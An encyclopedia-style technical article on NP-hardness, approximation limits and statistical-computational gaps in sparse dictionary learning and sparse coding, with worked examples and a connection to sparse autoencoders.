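# Computational hardness and statistical-computational gaps in sparse dictionary learning

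## The problem and the kinds of hardness

In sparse dictionary learning, a problem in statistics and signal processing, the task is to find a set of directions such that each vector in a dataset is a combination of only a few of them. The set is called the dictionary, and each direction is called an atom. Engineers use learned dictionaries to fill in missing parts of images, to remove noise and blur, and to represent speech and music. According to *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014), they do so because a dictionary fitted to the data allows much sparser descriptions than a fixed one, such as a set of cosine waves.

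The standard model is y = Ax + e. Here y is a data vector of d numbers, and A is the dictionary, a d × m matrix whose columns are the atoms. The code x is a list of m coefficients, of which only about s are nonzero, and e is noise. In many random versions of the model, each coefficient is nonzero independently with probability ρ, so s is about ρm. The dictionary is complete when m = d and overcomplete when m > d. A data set holds N data vectors, which share the same A but have different codes. The observer sees only the d × N matrix Y whose columns are the data vectors. The codes are the columns of an m × N matrix X, and without noise Y = AX.

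Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a neural network computes from its internal activity, work with the same equation. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input such as "is written in French") than a layer has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a model in which each feature has its own direction, and a layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. This is y = Ax with an overcomplete A, and x is sparse because typically few features are nonzero on any one input. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, trained on unlabelled data to reconstruct activations as sparse combinations of directions it learns, so it is a dictionary learner. If no efficient algorithm can recover an overcomplete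 dictionary for some range of d, m, s and N, a sparse autoencoder will also fail in that range, at least to the extent that real activations follow the model.

### What it means to recover a dictionary

Even unlimited noiseless data do not determine A exactly. Every data vector stays the same if we double an atom's length and halve its coefficients, reverse the sign of both, or renumber the atoms along with their coefficients. In matrix form, AX = (APD)(D⁻¹PᵀX) for any permutation matrix P and any invertible diagonal matrix D, and the new codes have exactly as many nonzeros as the old. Fixing every atom to length one removes the ambiguity of scale but not of order and sign, as *Dictionary Identification* (2009) explains, so m!·2ᵐ equally good dictionaries remain. "Recovering A" therefore means recovering it up to these changes, and *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018)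 calls a factorisation "essentially unique" when every other one differs from it only by such changes.

A small example in the plane shows why one might hope for even that much. Take d = 2 and m = 3, with atoms of length one at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Let each code have a single nonzero entry, either +1 or −1. Then there are only six possible data vectors, a₁, a₂, a₃ and their negatives, which are the corners of a regular hexagon. Suppose each appears once in the data.

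The usual first step with such data is to compute the covariance. The squares of the first coordinates are 1, 1 and four times 1/4, which average 1/2. The squares of the second coordinates are 0, 0 and four times 3/4, which also average 1/2. The products of the two coordinates are −√3/4 for a₂ and its negative and +√3/4 for a₃ and its negative, so they cancel. The covariance matrix is therefore half the identity, and the variance is the same in every direction. Principal component analysis looks for the directions of greatest variance, so it cannot single out any line through the origin. Rotating all three atoms by 30° would give different data with exactly the same covariance.

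Counting nonzeros distinguishes the two dictionaries. With the original atoms, the six data vectors need six nonzeros in total, and no dictionary can do better because each nonzero vector needs at least one. The turned atoms lie on the lines at 30°, 90° and 150°, which pass through no corner of the hexagon, so each data vector needs two nonzeros, for a total of twelve. Any three atoms that achieve a total of six must include one on each of the three lines through opposite corners, so they are the original atoms up to order, sign and scale. If the atoms have unit length, there are 3!·2³ = 48 such dictionaries.

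In the same example, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, so a₁ also equals −a₂ − a₃, and knowing the dictionary is not enough to determine which atoms produced a given data vector. Sparsity determines the code here, because only one code for a₁ has a single nonzero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates the general condition from the classical theory, which uses the spark of A, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If the spark exceeds 2s, no vector has two different codes with s or fewer nonzeros. The hexagon's spark is 3, which is enough for s = 1 but not for s = 2. Any two of the atoms span the plane, so every vector in it has a code from each of the three pairs.

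If different s-sparse codes always give different data under a dictionary, then enough varied samples determine that dictionary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that a suitable set of N = m(s−1)·C(m,s) + m samples is enough, up to an error in the dictionary proportional to the noise, where C(m,s) is the number of ways to choose s atoms out of m. For m = 100 and s = 5, N is about 30 billion. Random models need far fewer samples. The theorem does not address how long a computer would need to find the dictionary from the samples.

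### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Dictionary learning is hard" can be a claim about any of four tasks.

In *sparse coding*, the dictionary A and the signal y are given, and the task is to find the x with the fewest nonzeros for which Ax = y, exactly or approximately.

In *sparsest factorisation*, we are given data Y and a number of atoms m, and must find A and X such that AX = Y and X has as few nonzeros as possible. Y may be any matrix, and we don't assume that a true dictionary generated it. The limit on m is essential because, as Tillmann points out, with m = N one could use the data vectors themselves as atoms and give each a code with one nonzero.

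In the *recovery* problem, we assume that a true dictionary A generated the data, and the goal is to find A. A recovery algorithm only has to work on typical data from the stated random model, and it can exploit the model's regularities, such as independent coefficients.

*Certification* means proving that an answer is right. Multiplying A by X and counting nonzeros confirms that a factorisation is valid and shows how sparse it is, but does not rule out a sparser one. For the hexagon, ruling one out took a single line. A weaker claim is that some factorisation has at most a given number of nonzeros. Tillmann left open whether this claim, when true, always has a proof that a computer can check quickly. One difficulty in the overcomplete case is that the entries of A and X solve a system of quadratic equations whose solutions may have no short exact description.

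These tasks can differ greatly in difficulty even when the dictionary is complete. If A is square and invertible, sparse coding is trivial, because x = A⁻¹y is the only code. Yet Tillmann proved that finding the sparsest factorisation is NP-hard even when m = d. Recovery can also be easy for a square dictionary. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* cites work on random codes in which about m log m samples suffice for an efficient algorithm, provided that s is at most of order √m.

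Most popular methods for dictionary learning solve a sparse coding problem in every round, and sparse coding with an overcomplete dictionary is NP-hard in general. Tillmann observes that this suggests but does not prove that dictionary learning is intractable, since some other algorithm might avoid those subproblems.

### Hardness in the worst case

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Theorists define "efficient" this way, although an algorithm would be useless in practice if the power were large enough. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate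 the difference with a Sudoku, which can take a long time to fill in but seconds to check.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers prove this with a reduction, a polynomial-time procedure that converts any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new problem, so that solving the new instance also solves the original. An NP-hardness result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

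The conjecture was still open in early December 2026, when Lance Fortnow reviewed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two related results from Anthropic and OpenAI: proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes time exponential in its number of variables. The refutation removes the support for hardness results that assumed this hypothesis, but doesn't affect those that assume only P ≠ NP. Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%.

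### Hardness for typical inputs

If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare and peculiar. For example, the chain of reductions behind Tillmann's theorem starts from a problem about cutting a graph in two and ends with a data matrix of zeros and ones that encodes the graph. Random draws from y = Ax + e look nothing like that matrix, and an algorithm that fails on it may do very well on them. Fortnow likewise points out that P ≠ NP is compatible with software that works fine on the problems people care about.

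Some NP-hard problems are easy on random inputs. A Hamiltonian path is a route through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and itself in NP, but an algorithm can do it in expected linear time on a random graph, as noted in *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022). Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, call it a major open question whether P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on average, and the question was still open in 2022. For statistical problems like dictionary learning, Wein (2025) writes in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that the tools to derive hardness from P ≠ NP do not exist at present.

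Researchers instead observe a statistical-computational gap in many such problems. This is a range of parameters in which unlimited computation could recover the hidden answer but no polynomial-time algorithm is known or believed to do so. The simplest example is the planted clique problem. It starts with a random graph on n vertices in which each pair is joined with probability 1/2. Then k vertices are chosen at random and all joined to one another, and the task is to find them. As k grows, the problem passes through three regions.

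| Region | Clique size k | With a million vertices | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | below 2 log₂ n | below about 40 | No procedure can reliably detect that there is a planted clique |
| Hard | from 2 log₂ n to about √n | about 40 to 1,000 | Exhaustive search succeeds, in time n^O(log n); no polynomial-time algorithm is known |
| Easy | above about √n | above about 1,000 | Polynomial-time algorithms succeed |

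For dictionary learning, the horizontal axis could be the number of samples N, the sparsity s, or the ratio m/d of atoms to dimensions. A complete diagram would need an axis for each.

Statisticians can prove that a region is impossible, and an algorithm with a proof of correctness shows that a region is easy. "Hard" is a weaker label, meaning that people have looked for an efficient algorithm and not found one. It also makes sense only if the hidden answer is random as well as the noise, because if the clique sat in one fixed place, a trivial algorithm could have that place written into it. In dictionary learning, this means drawing A itself at random.

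No one has been able to prove this hardness from P ≠ NP, so the evidence for it comes from showing that large families of algorithms fail. Low-degree lower bounds rule out every method that computes a polynomial of small degree in the data, such as counting the edges of a graph (degree 1) or its triangles (degree 3). An algorithm in the statistical query (SQ) model has access only to noisy averages of functions over the data distribution, not to individual samples. SQ lower bounds show that such an algorithm fails if it uses too few averages or if the averages are too noisy. Sum-of-squares (SoS) lower bounds apply to a hierarchy of semidefinite programs, a kind of convex optimisation problem, whose power and running time both increase with a parameter called the degree.

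Each of these results is a theorem about a particular family of algorithms and needs no unproved assumption. Extending them to every polynomial-time algorithm is a conjecture, and Wein, who works on the low-degree method, urges readers not to be overconfident about it. Many of the bounds concern detection, which means deciding whether there is any hidden structure, and this can be strictly easier than recovery, which means finding the structure. For example, suppose the planted clique is replaced by a patch that is merely denser than the rest of the graph. For some parameters, counting all the edges reveals that a patch is present, but no known efficient algorithm can locate it.

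## 1995 to 2024: finding a sparse code when the dictionary is known

When the dictionary A is known, the remaining problem is sparse coding, which means finding the sparsest code x for a data vector y. Without noise, x must satisfy Ax = y. With noise, the length of Ax − y can be at most a tolerance t. Each data vector is a separate problem, so the number of samples N does not matter.

An obvious method is to go through every set of s atoms, fit the coefficients by least squares, and stop when the fit is good enough. With m = 1,000 and s = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. For any fixed s, the number of sets is less than mˢ, which is polynomial in m, so the hardness results below concern problems in which s grows with d and m.

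### From covering a set to coding a vector

The hardness proofs start from set cover, the problem of choosing as few subsets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain every element. A cover is exact if the chosen subsets do not overlap. Deciding whether an exact cover exists is NP-complete even if every subset has three elements, a version known as exact cover by 3-sets.

Any such puzzle translates into a sparse coding problem in three steps:

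1. Give A one row for each element, so that d is the number of elements.
2. Give A one column for each subset, with a 1 in the rows of the elements it contains and 0 elsewhere, so that m is the number of subsets.
3. Let y be the vector of d ones.

Each row's equation now requires the coefficients of the subsets containing that row's element to add up to 1. Here is an instance with six elements and seven triples.

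| Element | a₁ = {1,2,3} | a₂ = {1,2,4} | a₃ = {1,3,5} | a₄ = {2,4,6} | a₅ = {2,5,6} | a₆ = {3,4,5} | a₇ = {1,4,6} | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each atom is nonzero in only three rows, so one atom cannot produce six ones, and two atoms can do so only if their triples do not overlap. The only such pair is a₃ and a₄, so the sparsest code gives each of them a coefficient of 1. In general, every code for the all-ones vector needs at least d/3 nonzeros, and a code with exactly d/3 exists if and only if the puzzle has an exact cover. A fast algorithm for finding the sparsest code would therefore also solve exact cover by 3-sets fast.

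The cover has to be exact because a cover with overlaps need not yield a code. Without a₄, for example, the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {2,5,6} still cover all six elements. But elements 1, 4 and 6 each lie in only one of these triples, so all three coefficients must be 1, and rows 2, 3 and 5 then add up to 2. The six remaining atoms allow only one code, with 1/2 on each of a₁, a₅, a₆ and a₇, so the sparsest code has four nonzeros even though the smallest cover has three subsets. Every code does yield a cover, since if an element were outside all the chosen subsets, its row would require 0 = 1.

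Garey and Johnson's 1979 catalogue of NP-complete problems listed the noiseless problem. Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, proved that it stays NP-hard with an error tolerance. Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda (1997), in *Adaptive greedy approximations*, proved that the reverse problem, minimising the error with a fixed number of atoms, is also NP-hard. Both proofs reduce from exact cover by 3-sets, as Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019) recount in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*.

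Practitioners often instead minimise the squared error plus λ times the number of nonzeros. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier hardness proofs for this version were invalid, and gave a proof for λ between 0 and 3. In the all-ones instance, using one fewer triple lowers the penalty by λ but leaves at least three rows with an error of 1 each, so an exact cover is still optimal for λ below 3. They also observed that requiring non-negative coefficients does not make the problem easier, because the codes for exact covers contain only zeros and ones.

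### Allowing extra atoms and extra error

Amaldi and Kann (1995), in *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems*, proved that approximating the sparsest code to within any constant factor is also NP-hard. If some code has s nonzeros, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding one with at most 2s, or even 10s, unless P = NP.

Results of this kind need set-cover instances with a gap, which Tillmann gets from a reduction that turns a logical formula into a set-cover instance with a known number k. If some assignment satisfies the formula, k of the subsets form an exact cover. If none does, every cover, exact or not, has at least (1 − α) ln(d) · k subsets, where α can be any constant between 0 and 1. Because the cover in the first case is exact, it gives a code with k nonzeros. In the second case, every code has at least (1 − α) ln(d) · k nonzeros, because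 the subsets corresponding to its nonzeros form a cover. An algorithm that always came within a factor smaller than (1 − α) ln(d) of the optimum would therefore decide whether formulas are satisfiable.

All these proofs allow the algorithm to use too many atoms or to make an error, but not to do both to a large extent. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) allows both at once. Enlarging the error is the easier part. In an instance without a small cover, a code with too few atoms misses at least one element, so its squared error is at least 1. Stacking r copies of the matrix raises this lower bound to r. The bound cannot exceed d, the squared error of the all-zeros code.

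Increasing the number of atoms takes more work, because a simple greedy algorithm solves set cover to within a factor of about ln d, and a reduction that relies on small covers alone cannot do better. Foster and colleagues use the difference between covers and codes seen above when a₄ was missing. They build systems of subsets in which small collections may cover every element, but no small linear combination comes near the all-ones vector unless it uses both a subset and its complement. This requirement is weaker than ruling out small covers, so it can be met with far fewer elements, which allows a far larger gap.

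| Result | Atoms the answer may use when s suffice | Squared error allowed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan | s | t² | P ≠ NP |
| Amaldi and Kann | 2^(log^(1−ε) m) · s | 0 | Some NP problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithm |
| Tillmann | (1 − α) ln(d) · s | 0 or t² | P ≠ NP |
| Foster and colleagues | 2^(log^(1−ε) m) · s | m^C₁ · d^(1−C₂) | Some NP problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithm, even a randomised one |
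| Foster and colleagues | m^c · s for some c > 0 | m^C₁ · d^(1−C₂) | Some NP problems have no randomised polynomial algorithm, and the Biregular Projection Games Conjecture holds |

Here ε, C₁ and C₂ are any positive constants. The factor 2^(log^(1−ε) m) grows faster than any power of log m but more slowly than any power of m. With base-2 logarithms and m about a million, it is about 22 for ε = 0.5 and about 29,000 for ε = 0.1. A quasi-polynomial algorithm takes time n^(polylog n) on an input of size n. The assumption that some NP problems have no such algorithm is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not by itself refute this assumption.

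Foster and colleagues extended both of their theorems to data with Gaussian noise added to y, so the problem remains hard when the data are noisy. But the hardness depends on the dictionary, a matrix of zeros and ones that encodes a formula.

### Dictionaries for which the code is easy to find

Two fast methods are widely used. Basis pursuit, or ℓ1 minimisation, replaces the number of nonzeros with the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which turns the problem into a linear program. The Lasso is its counterpart for noisy data. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy method that repeatedly selects the atom with the largest inner product with what remains of y, then refits all selected atoms by least squares.

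Both methods succeed if the atoms point in sufficiently different directions. Scale every atom to length one, and let the coherence μ be the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. *Greed is Good* (2004) proves that both methods recover every code with s nonzeros if

s < ½(1 + 1/μ).

To see why the greedy method works, let y be a combination of s atoms with largest absolute coefficient c. The inner product of y with the atom that carries this coefficient is at least c − (s − 1)μc in absolute value, since each of the other s − 1 atoms can cancel at most μc. For an atom outside the code, the inner product is at most sμc in absolute value. The lower bound exceeds the upper bound exactly when s < ½(1 + 1/μ), so the method then selects a correct atom. What remains of y is still a combination of the same s atoms, so the argument repeats until all s have been selected.

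One dictionary with small coherence combines the coordinate vectors in dimension d = 1,024 with the columns of a normalised Hadamard matrix, which are orthogonal to one another and have entries of ±1/32. This gives m = 2,048 and μ = 1/32, so the condition holds for s up to 16. In the seven-triple dictionary, a₁ and a₂ share two of their three elements, so μ = 2/3 after scaling and the condition holds only for s = 1. It therefore doesn't cover the sparsest code for the all-ones vector, which has two nonzeros.

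The guarantee fails there. Every column of that matrix sums to 3 and y sums to 6, so the coefficients of any valid code sum to 2. All non-negative codes, including the exact cover and the code with four halves, therefore have the same ℓ1 norm, and a linear program may return either of these two or a mixture of them. The same happens in every instance of exact cover by 3-sets that has non-negative codes besides the exact covers.

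Coherence is a pessimistic measure because it depends only on the most correlated pair of atoms. When m is at least 2d, it cannot fall much below 1/√d, so the condition never covers more than about √d nonzeros. For 2,048 random atoms in 1,024 dimensions, μ is typically about 0.16, and the condition allows s = 3. ℓ1 methods do much better on random dictionaries. When the dictionary has independent Gaussian entries, these methods succeed once d is about s log m (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024, *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems*). In this example, that allows an s of around 130, ignoring constant factors.

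The usual explanation is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most s nonzeros, so that A nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors. According to Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, ℓ1 minimisation recovers every s-sparse code if the property holds for 2s nonzeros with δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Random matrices are very likely to have it.

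ℓ1 minimisation recovers every s-sparse code if and only if, for every nonzero vector z with Az = 0, the s largest entries of z in absolute value account for less than half of its ℓ1 norm. The three atoms of the hexagon in the first section add up to zero, so every such z is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). One entry makes up a third of the norm and two make up two thirds, so ℓ1 minimisation recovers every 1-sparse code in that example but not every 2-sparse code.

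### Checking that a dictionary is good

Computing the coherence takes about m²/2 inner products, but the sharper conditions are much harder to check. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that it is NP-hard to compute the spark (the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms), the best constant δ in the restricted isometry property, or the corresponding constant in the nullspace condition. Even verifying the restricted isometry property for a given δ is NP-hard.

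Their proof for the spark starts from the problem of finding a clique of k vertices in a graph, meaning k vertices that are all joined to one another. Each edge becomes an atom with a 1 in the rows of its two endpoints, so the k(k−1)/2 atoms from a clique have nonzero entries in only k rows. Tillmann and Pfetsch then append k(k−1)/2 − k − 1 rows of numbers chosen to avoid accidental dependencies. The clique's atoms now have nonzero entries in k(k−1)/2 − 1 rows, one fewer than the number of atoms, so they are linearly dependent. The proof also shows that only a clique of k vertices gives a minimal dependent set of k(k−1)/2 atoms, so any method that finds such a set also finds the clique.

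A user of a random dictionary can thus be almost sure that ℓ1 minimisation will work, but has no general way to confirm it for their particular matrix. Individual answers are sometimes easier to check. The coherence condition, s < ½(1 + 1/μ), also ensures that 2s is below the spark, so any code with s nonzeros is provably the sparsest, whatever method produced it.

### Correlated atoms

Statisticians study the same equation under the name sparse linear regression. The columns of A are explanatory variables, and each row is one observation of all of them. Their number of samples is therefore the data dimension d here, so a claim that regression needs s² samples means that d must be about s² to decode a single vector. They usually aim to remove the noise from y, and measure success by the prediction error ‖Ax̂ − Ax‖²/d, where x̂ is the estimated code.

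Strong correlations between atoms can defeat the Lasso even in simple cases. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are nearly equal, with a difference of length 0.01, and y = 100(a₁ − a₂). This code has two nonzeros, but its ℓ1 norm is 200. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 other random atoms, some combinations of those atoms reproduce y exactly with an ℓ1 norm below 50, so ℓ1 minimisation returns a code like these instead of the sparse one. Kelner, Koehler and colleagues (2024), in *Lasso with Latents*, cite a result that with one such pair among otherwise independent columns, the Lasso needs d to be of order m even without noise. They add that the problem itself is not hard, since two nearly equal columns are easy to spot and treat separately.

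The restricted condition number κ measures such near-dependence. It is the ratio between the largest and smallest values of ‖Ah‖² over unit vectors h with a limited number of nonzeros. If two unit atoms have an inner product of 0.9, κ is at least 19, because ‖Ah‖² is 1.9 when h weights them equally and 0.1 when the weights are equal but opposite in sign. Efficient algorithms can match the error of the best s-atom code, up to a small additive term, if they use on the order of κs atoms.

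Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares*, proved that, assuming the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve this to κ^(1−γ)s for any fixed γ > 0. A Gemini-based AI system at Google first found the proof. Under the hypothesis, it is computationally hard to distinguish a graph in which some small set of vertices has almost all its edges inside the set from one in which every set of that size has almost all its edges going outside. The atoms in the hard instances are linearly independent, so the dictionary is not overcomplete, and the hardness comes entirely from choosing which few atoms to use.

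All these worst-case theorems apply only to algorithms that return a fairly sparse answer. An algorithm that only has to remove the noise could return a dense x̂, and some learning problems that are NP-hard when the answer must take a restricted form become easy without that restriction. Buhai, Ding and Tiegel (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression*, gave evidence of hardness that covers dense answers too. In their model, the rows of A are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown covariance matrix, so the columns can be correlated.

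The reduction starts from a detection problem called sparse PCA with a negative spike. The input is a matrix with d rows and m + 1 columns. Either all entries are independent standard Gaussians, or the rows have variance below 1 along one hidden direction with s + 1 nonzero entries. In the extreme case, this variance is zero, so the columns satisfy an exact linear relation with s + 1 terms, and each column in the relation is a combination of the s others. To test for a hidden direction, treat a column from the relation as y and the remaining columns as the dictionary, then run a regression algorithm. If the other columns predict y better than independent columns could, a hidden direction is present.

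A good regression algorithm would therefore solve the detection problem, and Buhai and colleagues proved low-degree and statistical query lower bounds for detection when d is below roughly s². With unlimited computation, about s log(m/s) rows are enough. For m = 10,000 and s = 50, ignoring constants, s² is 2,500 and s log(m/s) is about 265. The bound is nearly tight for these instances, because the Lasso solves them with about s² log m rows. Buhai and colleagues also point out that Gaussian elimination and the lattice algorithm LLL fall outside both lower-bound frameworks.

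Kelner and colleagues independently found the same reduction and also gave an algorithm. In their main model, a few unobserved variables cause the correlations, so the covariance matrix is the sum of a diagonal matrix and a matrix of small rank h. For each atom, their algorithm measures how much is left over after approximating it with nearly sparse combinations of the others. If little is left over, the algorithm halves that atom's scale, which lowers the penalty on its coefficient, and then measures again. After this rescaling, the Lasso succeeds with about (s² + h) log m rows. When h is at most of order s², this number of rows nearly matches the lower bound, which assumes that low-degree polynomials are as powerful as any polynomial-time algorithm for the detection problem.

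Gupte and colleagues instead base average-case hardness on lattice problems, which cryptographers already believe are hard in the worst case. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some basis vectors, and the problem is to find the lattice point closest to a given nearby point. In the version they use, the D unknown integers are all +1 or −1. They split these into s blocks and create an atom for every possible pattern of signs in a block, which gives m = s · 2^(D/s) atoms. Choosing the signs then amounts to choosing one atom per block. An algorithm that depended sufficiently less on the conditioning of A than the Lasso does would improve on a standard method for the lattice problem. This evidence applies to all efficient algorithms that produce sparse output, but only for badly conditioned dictionaries.

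Not every correlated dictionary is hard. Buhai (2025), in *Lasso and Partially-Rotated Designs*, showed that atoms the code does not use may be correlated with one another in any way, provided that the active atoms have a random orientation relative to them. The Lasso then needs about (s log m)/λ rows, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the active atoms. So if the active atoms are well separated, correlations among the unused ones do not increase the number of rows needed.

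*Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos, 2025) puts almost no restriction on the dictionary and instead assumes that the set of active atoms is uniformly random. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm that needs about s⁴ log m rows for a fixed accuracy, with only a doubly logarithmic dependence on conditioning. In any hard instance that requires more rows, the active atoms must therefore depend on the dictionary's geometry, as they do through the hidden direction in the 2024 reductions. For s = 50, s⁴ is over six million, so the theorem is more useful for showing where hardness can lie than as a practical guarantee. The theorem bounds the error in Ax rather than in x. If two atoms are almost identical, an estimate can remove nearly all the noise from y and still attribute the signal to the wrong atom.

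## 2010 to 2015: learning the dictionary is NP-hard

If finding sparse codes for a known dictionary is hard, finding the codes and the dictionary together should be harder. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls dictionary learning "conceptually, an even harder problem" than sparse coding. This intuition is sound but doesn't prove hardness, since another algorithm might avoid the sparse coding step.

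Sorting, for example, is easy, even though one could sort a list of numbers by marking them on a line and solving a travelling salesman problem to find the shortest route through the marks. A dictionary learner can also choose its atoms, which a sparse coder cannot. In the seven-triple puzzle of the previous section, a learner that receives only the all-ones vector can make that vector an atom and code it with one nonzero coefficient, so it never has to look for an exact cover.

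Extra data can remove this freedom. Suppose the data set contains six copies of each of the seven triples and the all-ones vector, and we want the sparsest factorisation with m = 7. If the atoms are the seven triples, the 42 copies need one nonzero each and the all-ones vector needs two, which makes 44. A dictionary that lacks one of the triples needs at least two nonzeros for each of its six copies, which brings the total to at least 49. The original dictionary is therefore the best one, and its code for the all-ones vector gives the solution to the puzzle. With d copies of each triple, the same argument works for every instance of exact cover by 3-sets.

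This argument relies entirely on the difficulty of sparse coding, so it does not apply when sparse coding is easy. It also proves little about approximate answers, because the copies account for nearly all the nonzeros. Tillmann's theorems cover both cases.

### Sparsifying a matrix

Tillmann sets m = d and takes a data matrix Y whose d rows are linearly independent. Any A with AX = Y must then be invertible, so X = A⁻¹Y. Writing B for A⁻¹, the problem is to find an invertible d × d matrix B that gives BY the fewest nonzeros. Since the rows of BY form a basis of the row space of Y, this is the same as finding the sparsest basis of a given subspace. The problem is called matrix sparsification, and numerical analysts had worked on it since the 1980s because computations with sparse matrices are faster.

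Take d = 2 and N = 4, with

Y = [1 1 1 0; 1 1 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Y has six nonzeros. If α and β are the weights on the two rows, their combination is (α+β, α+β, α, β). It has two nonzeros when β = −α, and at least three in every other case except α = β = 0. A basis can contain only one multiple of (0, 0, 1, −1), so the minimum is 2 + 3 = 5. One optimal choice is

B = [1 0; 1 −1], BY = [1 1 1 0; 0 0 1 −1].

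This B is its own inverse, so the atoms are its columns, (1, 1) and (0, −1). The data vectors are (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The saving comes from making the repeated vector an atom.

A greedy rule finds the sparsest basis of any subspace. It starts with the sparsest nonzero vector, then repeatedly adds the sparsest vector that is not a linear combination of those already chosen, until the basis is complete. Coleman and Pothen (1986), in *The Null Space Problem I*, showed that this rule characterises the sparsest bases of a null space, the set of vectors that a matrix sends to zero. Gottlieb and Neylon (2010), in *Matrix sparsification and the sparse null space problem*, observed that sparsifying a matrix is equivalent to finding such a basis. The hard step is therefore to find a single sparse vector in a subspace.

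That observation leads to a hardness proof. Given any matrix C, let the rows of Y be a basis of its null space. The sparsest nonzero vector in the row space of Y is the smallest linear dependency among the columns of C, and its number of nonzeros is the spark of C. The spark is NP-hard to compute, by the clique construction in the previous section, so finding this vector is NP-hard too. Tillmann (2013) gave this argument in *Computational Aspects of Compressed Sensing* and pointed out that the original hardness proof for the null space problem had misapplied a result about a different class of matrices.

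The 2014 paper relies instead on a 1983 thesis by McCormick, which reduces max cut to matrix sparsification. Max cut asks for a division of a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible running between them. A matrix of zeros and ones can encode this problem in the following way. Take a graph with n ≥ 3 vertices and |E| edges, and let K = |E| + 1. Give Y one row for each vertex and one extra row, so d = n + 1. Its columns are:

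- for each vertex, K columns with a 1 in that vertex's row only, and K columns with a 1 in that row and in the extra row;
- for each edge, one column with a 1 in the rows of its two endpoints and in the extra row.

Subtracting the rows of a group P of vertices from the extra row leaves exactly K nonzeros among each vertex's 2K columns, whether or not the vertex is in P. In an edge's column, the new entry is 1 minus the number of endpoints in P, which is zero exactly when the edge runs between P and the rest. Each cut edge therefore removes one nonzero. Subtracting a multiple of a vertex's row other than 0 or 1 would make all 2K of that vertex's entries nonzero, which would add more nonzeros than the edges could remove. The vertex rows are already as sparse as possible, so the largest reduction in nonzeros equals the size of the maximum cut. For a triangle, whose maximum cut is two, the total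 falls from 45 to 43.

The entries are only zeros and ones, so the hardness does not come from huge or badly scaled numbers. Bounding the atoms' length does not make the problem easier, because rescaling an atom leaves the number of nonzeros unchanged.

### Approximate answers and short proofs

Tillmann also proved that, for any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total number of nonzero coefficients within a factor of 2^(log^(1−ε) d) of the minimum, unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm. Amaldi and Kann proved a bound of the same form for sparse coding, under the same assumption.

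The result sharpens one by Gottlieb and Neylon, which had an exponent of about 1/2 instead of 1 − ε. The objective adds up all d rows, so a single row that is hard to sparsify barely affects the total. Gottlieb and Neylon therefore use a matrix with enough copies of the hard row to account for nearly all the nonzeros. They multiply the copies by numbers from a matrix in which every square submatrix is invertible, so that combining copies cannot produce many zeros. If the original problem has n unknowns, d is of order n³, so log d is only about three times log n and the factor keeps its form.

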